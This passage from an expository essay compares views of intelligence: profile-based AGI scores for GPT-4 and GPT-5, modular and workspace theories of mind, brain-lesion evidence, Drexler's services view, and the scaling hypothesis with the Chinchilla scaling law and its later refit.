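where $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s score on task $t$, between 0 and 1, and $Q$ gives the probability of each task. They also want evaluators to look at how success declines as tasks get harder, because two models with the same average may fail on very different tasks. This avoids any claim about a hidden quantity, but $Q$ does the same job as a set of weights. A hospital and a games studio would choose different distributions and might rank the same two models in opposite orders. For a hospital buying software, that would be no defect.

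### Two profiles for machines

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), including McGrew, used the CHC hierarchy in *A Definition of AGI* to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They chose ten domains, each worth up to 10 per cent, so a system with every ability on the list would score 100 per cent. They left out six physical or sensory abilities from the CHC list, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

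| Domain (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

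GPT-5 gets perfect scores in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A typical test of storage is to ask the system about something the user told it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this deficit as a kind of amnesia. They say developers work around it by putting more text into the model's context, which takes a lot of computation and doesn't scale to weeks of accumulated experience.

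The profile is informative, but Hendrycks and colleagues still add it up to one score, and that score depends on more than CHC theory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the theory fixes the structure of the domains, but researchers must choose the weights, how to adapt human tests to machines and how to combine the results. Chollet, for example, advises against using human lists of abilities as a strict template and would leave out crystallised abilities such as reading and writing. Without general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the three domains that depend most on acquired knowledge, GPT-4 would have 9 of the remaining 70 points (13 per cent) and GPT-5 would have 28 (40 per cent).

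Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest components limit its power. If that comparison is right, adding up the scores is also the wrong way to summarise them, because good mathematics can make up for absent memory in the total. They acknowledge that a system could score 90 per cent and still be badly impaired by a zero for memory storage, and they recommend reporting the profile along with the total.

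The scoring caps each domain at 10 per cent, so a system that calculated better than any mathematician would get no extra credit. Planning counts for only 1 per cent of the total, though it matters a great deal for an actively intelligent system. The scores are also old. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only these two models, so 57 per cent does not measure current AI.

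*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework Google DeepMind published in March 2026, has no total score. Shane Legg, who had proposed the universal intelligence measure with Hutter, co-wrote it. The framework lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, to test how well a system combines the basic ones.

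Evaluators would first test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions its developers have never seen. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least completed upper secondary education, and calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. A result below the human median on any faculty would indicate a weakness likely to matter in at least some real situations.

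If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. Human abilities correlate, so the real proportion would be higher, but many talented people would still fall short on at least one faculty. A system that passed would outperform at least half the sample on each faculty, though not the same half each time.

Burnell and colleagues give example profiles of hypothetical systems, and they report large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Evaluators also still have to choose weights within each faculty, because they combine several tasks into its score.

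The two frameworks differ over what to test. Hendrycks and colleagues regard an external search tool as a workaround that masks a weakness in the model's memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

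### Ranking without weights

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly drew a stronger conclusion from the profile view. He argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence isn't a single dimension. He pointed out that nobody has evidence for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but it is much worse than people at many other things.

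Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied that the conclusion doesn't follow. In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, he used the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes skills such as running, throwing, and hitting with accuracy and power. Every major-league centre fielder is still far better at it than Felten, because they all beat him at each skill.

Some invented scores show when a comparison like this works. Suppose system A scores 9 for language, 2 for spatial reasoning and 6 for memory, or (9, 2, 6) for short, and system B scores (5, 7, 6). With equal weights B is ahead by 18 to 17. If language counts double, A is ahead by 26 to 23. In general, with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, the difference between their totals is

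$$A - B = 4w_1 - 5w_2,$$

so the ranking depends on how much language matters compared with spatial reasoning. Now add system C, which scores (10, 8, 7). Its leads over the other two are

$$C - A = w_1 + 6w_2 + w_3, \qquad C - B = 5w_1 + w_2 + w_3.$$

Both are greater than zero for any positive weights. C dominates A and B, meaning it is at least as good at everything and better at something, so we can rank it above them without deciding how many points of memory are worth a point of language. GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 in the same way on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, since it never scores lower and often scores higher. GPT-5 is therefore the more capable of the two under any positive weights, although the figures of 27 and 57 per cent would change with the weights.

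The longer the list of abilities, the less often one system is better than another at all of them. If two systems were evenly matched and their abilities were unrelated, one would be better at everything a quarter of the time with three abilities, but only once in 512 times with ten. Even people aren't better than squirrels at everything if the list includes remembering where acorns are buried.

Most comparisons of intelligence don't require one side to be better at every ability, though. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn of human extinction from AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agree with Kelly that intelligence isn't a simple scalar quantity. But in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the book's website, they say this is also true of animal intelligence, yet there is a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees. A similar gap could open between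 AI and people.

Their reply makes sense if a ranking can hold for nearly all ways of weighting the abilities without holding for every one. Suppose a person scores 9 for language, planning and tool use but 3 for remembering acorns, while a squirrel scores 9 for acorns and 1 for the other three. The squirrel comes out ahead only if acorns carry more than four-sevenths of the total weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could fairly object that these four categories are a human choice, and that a list mostly of tasks squirrels excel at would reverse the result. But someone who wants to know whether machines could outdo people at science, business or war has much less choice about which abilities to count.

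*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, parodies Kelly's argument. It "proves" that no machine can be larger than a human, because largeness could mean height, weight or volume and people differ in all three. The parody is somewhat unfair to Kelly, since measures of size agree much more often than measures of thinking do. But it shows that having several measures does not by itself make a comparison meaningless.

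Kelly's second argument doesn't depend on the word "smarter". He thinks engineers always face trade-offs, so no single system will do everything better than people do. This is plausible for systems with similar resources. But a system with far more computation and data than another could make trade-offs and still be better at everything, just as a professional athlete who gives up some speed for strength may still be faster and stronger than an amateur.

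Felten expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another, with no single moment when they become more intelligent than people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages as long as human minds and AI systems have different architectures. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in an exchange with AGI Friday, also expects even very capable systems to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb. They may learn to avoid situations that expose their weaknesses, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room. But he thinks a system that attempts something really big will still run into problems it handles very badly.

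## The case for intelligence as an organisation of interacting parts

Two systems with the same ability profile can work quite differently. The essay *Beyond “Is AI Intelligent?”* describes two hypothetical systems with similar planning scores. One represents several possible futures, weighs them against its other concerns and revises the plan when circumstances change. The other produces equally good plans from learned statistical patterns. The essay defends the architectural view that scores are only evidence of how a system's parts work together. People who hold this view have to explain why a mind would have parts and what passes between them.

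### Why complex systems have parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, gave a general argument that doesn't mention brains. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when the phone rings he loses only the unit in his hands.

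If the chance of an interruption is $p$ each time a watchmaker adds a part, the average number of attempts he needs to complete a unit of $n$ parts is

$$\frac{(1-p)^{-n}-1}{p}.$$

With $p$ at 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million attempts to finish one watch. Hora completes 111 units of ten, at about 10.6 attempts each, or roughly 1,200 in all. Tempus therefore takes almost 2,000 times as long, though Simon's own rougher calculation gave 4,000. Simon argued that complex forms will likewise evolve much sooner if stable simpler forms exist along the way, even though evolution has no watchmaker. Most complex things in nature should then consist of parts within parts.

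Simon called many such systems nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts affect one another much more weakly than the elements inside each part do. His example is a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 30 and 20 degrees, and the room next door has two at 14 and 8. Within hours the first room settles at about 25 degrees and the second at about 11, almost as if the other room weren't there. Over several days both drift towards 18. During this slow drift one thermometer per room is enough, because only a room's average temperature affects its neighbour. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, worked out the mathematics, in which such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems plus a summary system with one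 variable for each.

If minds are like this, one part needs only a summary from another. A person picking up a lemon needs to know where it is, but doesn't need the signal from every cell in the eye. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, thought this view was a little optimistic, because some connections cut across the hierarchy and have effects that are hard to predict. Even a short message, such as the word "fire", can change everything a person is doing.

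Simon's watchmaker argument also assumes that something builds the system piece by piece. Training a neural network adjusts its connections together, and pausing the training doesn't undo what the network has learned. The argument therefore makes parts likely in an evolved brain but gives much less reason to expect them in a trained network.

### Fodor's modules

In his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a strict definition of a mental part, which he called a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine criteria. A module handles one kind of subject matter, starts automatically, works fast and produces fairly simple outputs. The rest of the mind can't access its intermediate steps, and the module can't use information held elsewhere in the mind. It has its own brain circuits, breaks down in characteristic ways,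 and develops in children on a characteristic schedule. A system counts as a module if it meets most of these criteria to an appreciable degree.

The most important criterion for a module is that it can't use knowledge from outside itself, which Fodor called informational encapsulation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who measures the lines and finds them equal still sees one as longer, so this knowledge doesn't reach the part of the mind that judges length.

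Even perception doesn't always fit. When a cough covers the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", people hear "wheel" in a sentence about an axle and "peel" in one about an orange, which suggests that hearing uses the wider context. Other apparent cases are weaker. People who have thrown a heavy ball at a target estimate that the target is farther away than people who have thrown a light one do. But the effect vanished when experimenters told people to report only how far away the target looked, so the heavy ball had probably changed their judgement rather than their sight.

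Fodor himself doubted that general reasoning is modular. When people decide what to believe, anything they know could be relevant. A heating technician working out why a boiler has lost pressure might remember last night's frost, or the neighbours drilling into a wall. She also has to judge how well an explanation fits with everything else she believes. An encapsulated module couldn't do either. Fodor concluded that the more a mental process depends on everything a person believes, the less anybody understands it.

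Peter Carruthers, who thinks the whole mind is made of modules, replies by loosening the definition of a module. In *The Mind is a System of Selected Modules* he objects that Fodor designed his criteria for input systems such as vision, so critics shouldn't apply them unchanged to the systems that form beliefs. He lets a module use some outside information as long as it can't use all of it. He argues that the mind must work this way because a process that searched everything a person knows would never finish. But a process could have access to all of that knowledge and search only part of it.

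*Modularity in cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) loosens the definition further by counting any functionally specialised mechanism as a module. This makes the claim that reasoning has modules much easier to believe, but less informative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dropping strict encapsulation makes a theory less able to explain why brain damage can remove one ability and spare others.

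### Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, divided the mind into much smaller pieces. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the idea to a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s. It had a camera and a mechanical hand for copying structures made from children's building blocks. Even this task needed more than one method. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from the camera image alone, so it also needed information about which objects were likely to be there.

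Minsky concluded that a mind is a society of many simple processes, which he called agents. No agent is intelligent alone, but groups of them, called agencies, can do complicated things. The robot's Builder agency, for example, relied on small programs such as See, Grasp and Move. Minsky also proposed a kind of memory, the K-line, which reactivates the agents that were active when the system solved a similar problem.

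Minsky (1988), in *ONR Final Report 1988*, expected agencies to have few connections. Each agency represents things in its own way, so it can't interpret another's inner workings and can only use its effects, as a driver uses an engine without knowing how it works. Agencies that manage others work from summaries, as in Simon's building example.

Minsky thought barriers between parts were as important as connections. He imagined a gene whose protein does one vital job in the heart and another in the brain. Any change to the gene that improves the heart will probably harm the brain, so neither can improve much. If a copying error duplicates the gene, one copy can keep doing the old job while the other changes.

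He therefore predicted that a single, highly connected neural network would suffer from interference if it had to learn several very different tasks, and that the interference would get worse as the network grew. Language models count against this prediction. One network can now translate, write programs and do mathematics, and larger networks have generally been better at all three, although training may have produced barriers inside them. Minsky's own design has not been tested comparably. Singh reported that few people had tried to implement much of it, partly because Minsky had presented it in fragments.

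### Making pancakes without buttermilk

The psychologists and computer scientists who build cognitive architectures (working models of a whole mind) have been more specific about what the parts send to one another. Allen Newell began one, Soar, which his students and others developed for more than thirty years, according to *The Expertise Level* (2022). The psychologist John Anderson created another, ACT-R. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom built the common model of cognition from what Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma, share. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) describes this model as an evolving consensus about what a humanlike mind must contain.

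The common model has five main parts. Perception takes in information from the world, and motor control produces movement. Declarative memory stores facts and experiences, and procedural memory stores skills. Working memory holds the current situation and goals, and most exchanges between the other parts go through it. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) describes a repeating cycle in which procedural memory selects one action based on the contents of working memory, and the action changes those contents. The action may be a request to declarative memory, a movement or a shift of attention.

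Suppose a cook is making pancakes and finds that there is no buttermilk.

| Stage | Route | What passes along it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Perception to working memory | The fridge contains milk and a lemon, but no buttermilk |
| Looking for a skill | Working memory to procedural memory | The goal and the missing ingredient, which match no practised routine |
| Searching | Procedural memory to declarative memory | A request for something that can replace buttermilk |
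| Remembering | Declarative memory to working memory | Lemon juice sours and thickens milk |
| Planning | Back and forth between working memory and procedural memory | Imagined steps: add juice, wait, mix the batter |
| Acting | Procedural memory to motor control | A command to squeeze the lemon into the milk |
| Checking | Perception to working memory | The milk is still thin, although the plan required it to thicken |
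| Correcting | Working memory to procedural memory, then to motor control | The mismatch, followed by a command to add more juice |

*System-1 and System-2 realized within the Common Model of Cognition* (2023) describes the rule this search follows. When no ready-made procedure fits, the system retrieves information from declarative memory and uses it to continue. Planning and checking both consist of ordinary cycles, so neither has its own module. The model can then learn by combining the steps into a new procedure, so that next time the cook reaches for the lemon straight away.

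Suppose that the missing ingredient no longer prompts a search of declarative memory. The cook could still tell a friend about lemon juice if asked, but doesn't think of it at the fridge. Or suppose that perception stops updating working memory after an action. The cook pours thin milk into the flour without noticing that the plan has gone wrong. Separate tests of eyesight, cooking knowledge and manual skill might find no fault in either cook. This kind of failure, which an ability profile can miss, is the best reason to study how the parts connect as well as how good each one is.

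Cutting other links removes other features of an actively intelligent system. If commands don't reach motor control, the cook can explain the substitution but can't make it, like the chatbot with the broken boiler. If long-term memory doesn't store the successful substitution, the cook has to solve the same problem again every time.

The model has some support from brain scans. *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021) cites an analysis of 200 people doing seven tasks. Activity across brain areas was correlated in ways consistent with the model's parts and connections, but these correlations don't show what the areas send one another.

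These architectures have been less successful as designs for machines. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), many cognitive architectures represent skills as rules, each with conditions to check and an action to take. People have usually written many of the rules by hand, and no such system has the range of a large language model, as Sutton's bitter lesson would predict. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has proposed a design that also has separate parts for perception, memory and action, but these parts learn most of what they do.

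### A shared workspace

Direct links between all parts of a mind would soon become unmanageable. Ten parts would need 45 two-way links, and a hundred would need 4,950. If each part connects only to a common exchange, a hundred parts need just a hundred links. The psychologist Bernard Baars built his global workspace theory, published in 1988, around such an exchange.

In Baars's theory, many specialised processes work at the same time, mostly unconsciously, and compete for a workspace that can hold very little. The winning message goes to all the other processes, so the process that sent it doesn't have to select which ones will be useful. If the cook smells burning while reading the recipe, that message may displace the recipe. Memory can then supply the fact that the pan is still on the stove, motor control can prepare a movement towards it, and language can produce a warning to anyone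 nearby.

Baars meant this as a theory of consciousness, but it can also serve as a design for sharing information, whether or not a system using it would be conscious. In 2005 Murray Shanahan and Baars argued that it helps with Fodor's problem. Each specialised process can check whether the current message is relevant to it, so no central reasoner has to search everything the person knows. The processes search in parallel, but the system still has to choose which message to broadcast next. If it chose poorly, the cook would keep thinking about lemons while the pan burned.

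### Language and problem solving in the brain

Brain imaging can directly test whether thinking uses the same brain areas as language. Language areas lie in slightly different places in different people, so averaging many brains can blur neighbouring areas together. In 2011 the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher therefore located these areas in each person separately, by comparing brain activity when the person read sentences and when they read made-up words. They then tested the same areas with other tasks, including arithmetic, working memory and music, and found little or no response.

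The neuroscientist John Duncan studies another network, in the frontal and parietal lobes, which he calls the multiple-demand network. In 2013 Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher compared easier and harder versions of seven tasks and found that much the same regions of this network were more active during the harder versions. The year before, they had shown that language areas and multiple-demand areas lie side by side within Broca's area, a region long associated with speech. This may explain some evidence against specialised brain regions, since a study that treats Broca's area as one region will find it active in many unrelated tasks.

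Studies of people with brain damage can show which areas a task needs, whereas brain scans show only which areas are active during it. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with brain damage who had lost most of their grammar. The men had trouble telling who did what to whom in sentences that would still make sense with the two names swapped. Yet they could solve subtraction problems, where the order of the numbers matters, and sums with brackets.

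Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues reported a larger comparison, with 80 patients, in 2018. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid reasoning, while damage to the language network predicted difficulty producing words but not a loss of fluid reasoning.

A double dissociation alone doesn't prove that two abilities use separate brain networks, but here scans of healthy people and the location of patients' injuries point to the same division. The evidence is good for adults, but it doesn't show that a child could learn arithmetic without language, since Varley's patients had learned it long before their injuries. It also doesn't show that a machine needs the same division. Even in people the two networks have to exchange information, for example when someone reads a recipe and works out half the quantities.

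### Intelligence without a single agent

All these theories describe the parts of one mind, but Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes on the future of AI, thinks the parts needn't belong to one mind. In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* he points out that people call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. A child may have few skills but learn quickly, while an expert with a certain kind of amnesia may perform very well and learn nothing new. Learning and performance normally go together in people, but AI developers usually separate them by training a model, testing it and then deploying it.

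Drexler concludes that intelligence is a resource and not an entity. Developers can copy a model millions of times, combine a vision model with a vehicle controller, or have one model delegate a task to another. A household could use one service to diagnose a faulty boiler, another to find the part and a third to book the repair, while a person decides what to do at each step. No single system would need the overall goal of keeping the house warm. Drexler thinks even superintelligent AI could take this form.

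Drexler's argument shows that high ability doesn't require a unified agent, but the services may not stay separate. If the household gives a program the goal of keeping the house warm and lets it call all three services, the combination starts to keep a goal over time and choose actions by their consequences. If it also keeps records and uses them the next winter, it begins to learn from the results. Drexler grants that powerful AI agents are possible, but he thinks their value is surprisingly small because other arrangements are equally capable and easier to manage. Developers have since invested in agents, which suggests that many of them disagree.

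*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) looks beyond the single mind in another way. Subhomoy Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to list 23 constraints on general intelligence. They include connecting symbols to the things they stand for, reasoning about causes, learning from earlier generations, taking part in institutions, and dealing with others whose interests differ. Bakshi examines six in depth and calls the other 17 candidates.

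Bakshi claims that none of these constraints reduces to another, and borrows the reasoning from an earlier paper by Fodor. Money can be coins, paper or database entries, so no law of physics about one kind of material could replace the laws of economics. Similarly, Bakshi argues, a full account of how symbols connect to objects wouldn't explain how institutions work. He infers that neither a single advance in architecture nor further scaling alone can produce artificial general intelligence.

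That inference goes too far. Two things can need separate explanations and still improve together for one reason. Height and vocabulary are different quantities, but a few more years of childhood increase both. Training on more data might similarly improve a model's grasp of both causes and institutions, even if no theory reduces one to the other. However, Bakshi points to evidence that progress hasn't transferred well, for example from language models to robots' control of their bodies. His case against scaling has to depend on this evidence rather than on the philosophical argument. In addition, many of his constraints concern relations between people, so they wouldn't correspond to modules even in a mind that met them all.

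### Why do the scores go together?

If a mind consists of separate parts, the positive correlations between mental tests need an explanation. The obvious explanation is that different tests use some of the same parts, and the multiple-demand network in the brain looks like a good candidate. It becomes more active during many kinds of difficult task, and damage to it impairs fluid reasoning, which depends heavily on g.

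Someone who favours an architecture of parts can accept this, because one of the parts can be general. In the common model, almost everything passes through working memory. A person whose working memory holds more or loses less would do better at most tests, even if vision, language and movement had separate circuits. This reply concedes something to the scalar view, because one part would then matter far more than the others. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that the mind consists only of narrow specialists.

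The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that even a general part isn't necessary. Suppose the mind has a very large number of small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If one test uses a share $p_i$ of the elements and another uses a share $p_j$, the expected correlation between them is

$$r_{ij} = \sqrt{p_i}\,\sqrt{p_j}.$$

This is Spearman's formula, with $\sqrt{p_i}$ in place of the loading on g. If a vocabulary test uses 64 per cent of the elements, a number-series test 49 per cent and a rotation test 36 per cent, the correlations between the tests are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. A single general factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would produce the same correlations, so correlations alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

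Thomson's model fits Minsky's many small agents better than Fodor's modules, because each test has to draw on a large share of the mind. Brain injuries count against the simplest version of the model, in which the elements are scattered evenly through the brain. Equal amounts of damage should then lower reasoning about equally wherever they occur, but Woolgar and colleagues found that location mattered. In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a compromise in which tests draw on many separate processes, but nearly all tests use a limited set of them, such as those that hold a goal in mind or suppress a distraction. Scores would then rise and fall together because the tests overlap most in these processes, without g being a single thing in the brain.

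## The case that scaling one general learner is enough

Even if a mind needs separate parts for memory, planning and language, engineers may not have to design them, because training might produce whatever parts are useful. The writer Gwern argued this in 2020 in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times the size of its predecessor. GPT-3 could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input, although its developers had trained it only to predict text.

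According to what Gwern calls the strong scaling hypothesis, researchers need only find one design that works fairly uniformly on many kinds of data and train ever larger networks of it. Sophisticated behaviour would then appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data at once. Gwern attributed a weaker version to the AI company DeepMind, whose researchers also expected to need enormous computation but thought they would have to invent the right algorithms first and assemble a mind module by module.

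The argument for the strong version is that, as the training problems become more numerous and varied, a general method becomes easier to learn than a separate answer to each. A small network that sees only a few sums can do well by memorising them. But there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and internet text contains many other kinds of sum. With enough sums, the most compact way to predict the answers is to add. Gwern thinks GPT-3 learned to pick up new tasks from examples for the same reason. When the training text contains enough different tasks, one general method for picking up tasks is more compact than a separate method for each.

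### What the bitter lesson favours

People who believe in scaling often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes the same pattern in several fields over 70 years of AI research. Most computer-chess researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive search. The same happened in computer Go twenty years later, where the successful programs also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Each time, building in human knowledge helped at first, but progress levelled off and a method that could use more computation overtook it. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem able to use more and more computation without limit.

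"The Bitter Lesson" is about which research methods work best in the long run, and it doesn't mention language models. The scaling hypothesis, by contrast, predicts what one kind of method will produce. Deep Blue shows the difference, since it supports the essay's lesson but could only play chess.

Sutton himself doubts that language models are a good example of the bitter lesson. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he called it "an interesting question" whether they are an example, because they use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge. Rogers (2026) raises the same doubt in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, so one can accept the bitter lesson, as he does, and still reject the scaling hypothesis for language models. Patel replied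 that a language model could be the starting point for a system that learns from experience.

### How prediction error falls

The best quantitative support for scaling is that prediction error falls smoothly as models grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described the fall with the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$L$ is the model's average error per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. It is the same negative logarithm that pretraining reduces, averaged over the text instead of summed. $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. $E$ is the error that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because some of what comes next can't be predicted with certainty, such as the name a novelist will choose for a new character. $A/N^\alpha$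 is the extra error from the network's limited size, and $B/D^\beta$ is the extra error from limited text. $A$ and $B$ set how large these two terms are, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E$ at 1.69, $A$ at 406.4, $B$ at 410.7, $\alpha$ at 0.34 and $\beta$ at 0.28. Ten times the parameters therefore divides the parameter term by $10^{0.34}$, or about 2.2. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives an error of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and the same text, the parameter term would fall to 0.038 and the total to 1.89. The model would then typically give the true next token a probability of about 15.1 per cent instead of 14.4. Enlarging the network further on the same text could never bring the error below 1.85, because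 $E$ and the data term would not change.

These numbers are now out of date, and the 2022 work had itself corrected an earlier result. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. Chinchilla then outperformed an earlier DeepMind model that used about the same computation for training but had four times as many parameters and less than a quarter of the training text.

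In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI recovered data from a graph in the 2022 paper and found that the published formula fitted the data poorly. The paper's margins of error were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required more than 600,000 training runs and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. The new fit changed the estimates for text much more than those for model size.

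| | 2022 fit | 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| Error that no model could remove ($E$) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla's parameter term | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Chinchilla's data term | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Ten times the parameters divides the parameter term by | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Ten times the text divides the data term by | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The values also depend on the text and the network's design, so neither column describes a current model. But the general pattern has lasted, with steady gains that require more and more resources.

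### Why lower error doesn't say which abilities appear

Gwern describes what a network learns as its error falls, measuring the error in bits per character. Each extra bit means the network gave the right character half the probability. A random guesser has an error of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the network's sentences start to make sense.

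After that, important mistakes hardly affect the average error. Suppose a model writes that Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Any reader would notice, but always guessing such pronouns at random, rather than always getting them right, would raise a model's average error by less than 0.02 bits. Forgetting that a character has died raises it even less. Gwern concludes that the last small reductions in error are the most valuable, because they require causal reasoning, common sense and an understanding of other people.

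But this also means the average error can't show which ability has improved, because it falls whether a model learns more football results or reasons better about causes. Gwern used an older formula to estimate that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's computation would reduce the error from 1.73 to 1.24. In an imaginary dialogue, Gwern is asked what such a model would learn, answers "I don't know", and adds that nobody else seems to know either.

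Smooth progress can also look sudden. If a task takes ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will finish the task about 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, that rises to about 60 per cent. The formula for $L$ doesn't give the number of steps in a task or the chance of getting each one right.

Gwern also argued that a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand what they understand. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) is a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, who points out that models already beat people at predicting the next token. Yet GPT-4 at the time solved only 1.7 per cent of a set of real programming problems. A model can make up for weak reasoning with a huge memory for names, dates and phrases, so matching the human average was a weaker test of understanding than Gwern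 expected. Perfect prediction would still require that understanding, but no real model predicts perfectly.

### From predicting people to acting like one

So far, all of this is about prediction. The argument that prediction leads to agency has five steps:

1. People with goals wrote most of the training text.
2. What they wrote depended on what they wanted, believed and planned, so a model that predicts the text very well has to represent those things.
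3. Training a large enough network on enough text will produce such a model.
4. If the input describes a good planner facing a problem, a model that predicts what the planner would write next will produce a plan.
5. A harness can carry out each step of the plan and add the result to the text. The model then predicts what the planner would do next, and the whole system pursues a goal.

For example, the input might describe an experienced heating technician who has found the pressure near zero and wants to identify the cause with as little effort as possible. The model predicts that she would look for damp patches under the radiators. The harness prompts the householder to check, adds the answer to the text, and runs the model again to continue it.

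Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, support step 2 in *The Persona Selection Model* with a story that a Claude model helped write after pretraining alone. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that continuing such a story requires a model of what each character wants and believes. A language model could also produce a single story like this by following a familiar plot, so studies of planning inside networks are a better test.

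Step 4 has a different weakness. A good predictor reproduces the limits of the writer it is predicting. If the input reads like the diary of a careless householder, the best prediction is a careless diagnosis. A prompt can describe an expert instead, but no training text shows how someone far better than any human expert would plan.

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model has to factor it, which is much harder than multiplying. The pretraining objective therefore rewards improvement beyond human ability, though nothing guarantees that training will achieve it.

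Some people reject this argument because, they say, a language model only predicts the next token. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* replies that this confuses two levels of description. At the level where an AI predicts tokens, people predict their next sensations, and they also make plans. This is a good answer to the claim that a prediction objective rules out planning, but it doesn't show that any particular model plans.

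### Is a simulated agent an agent?

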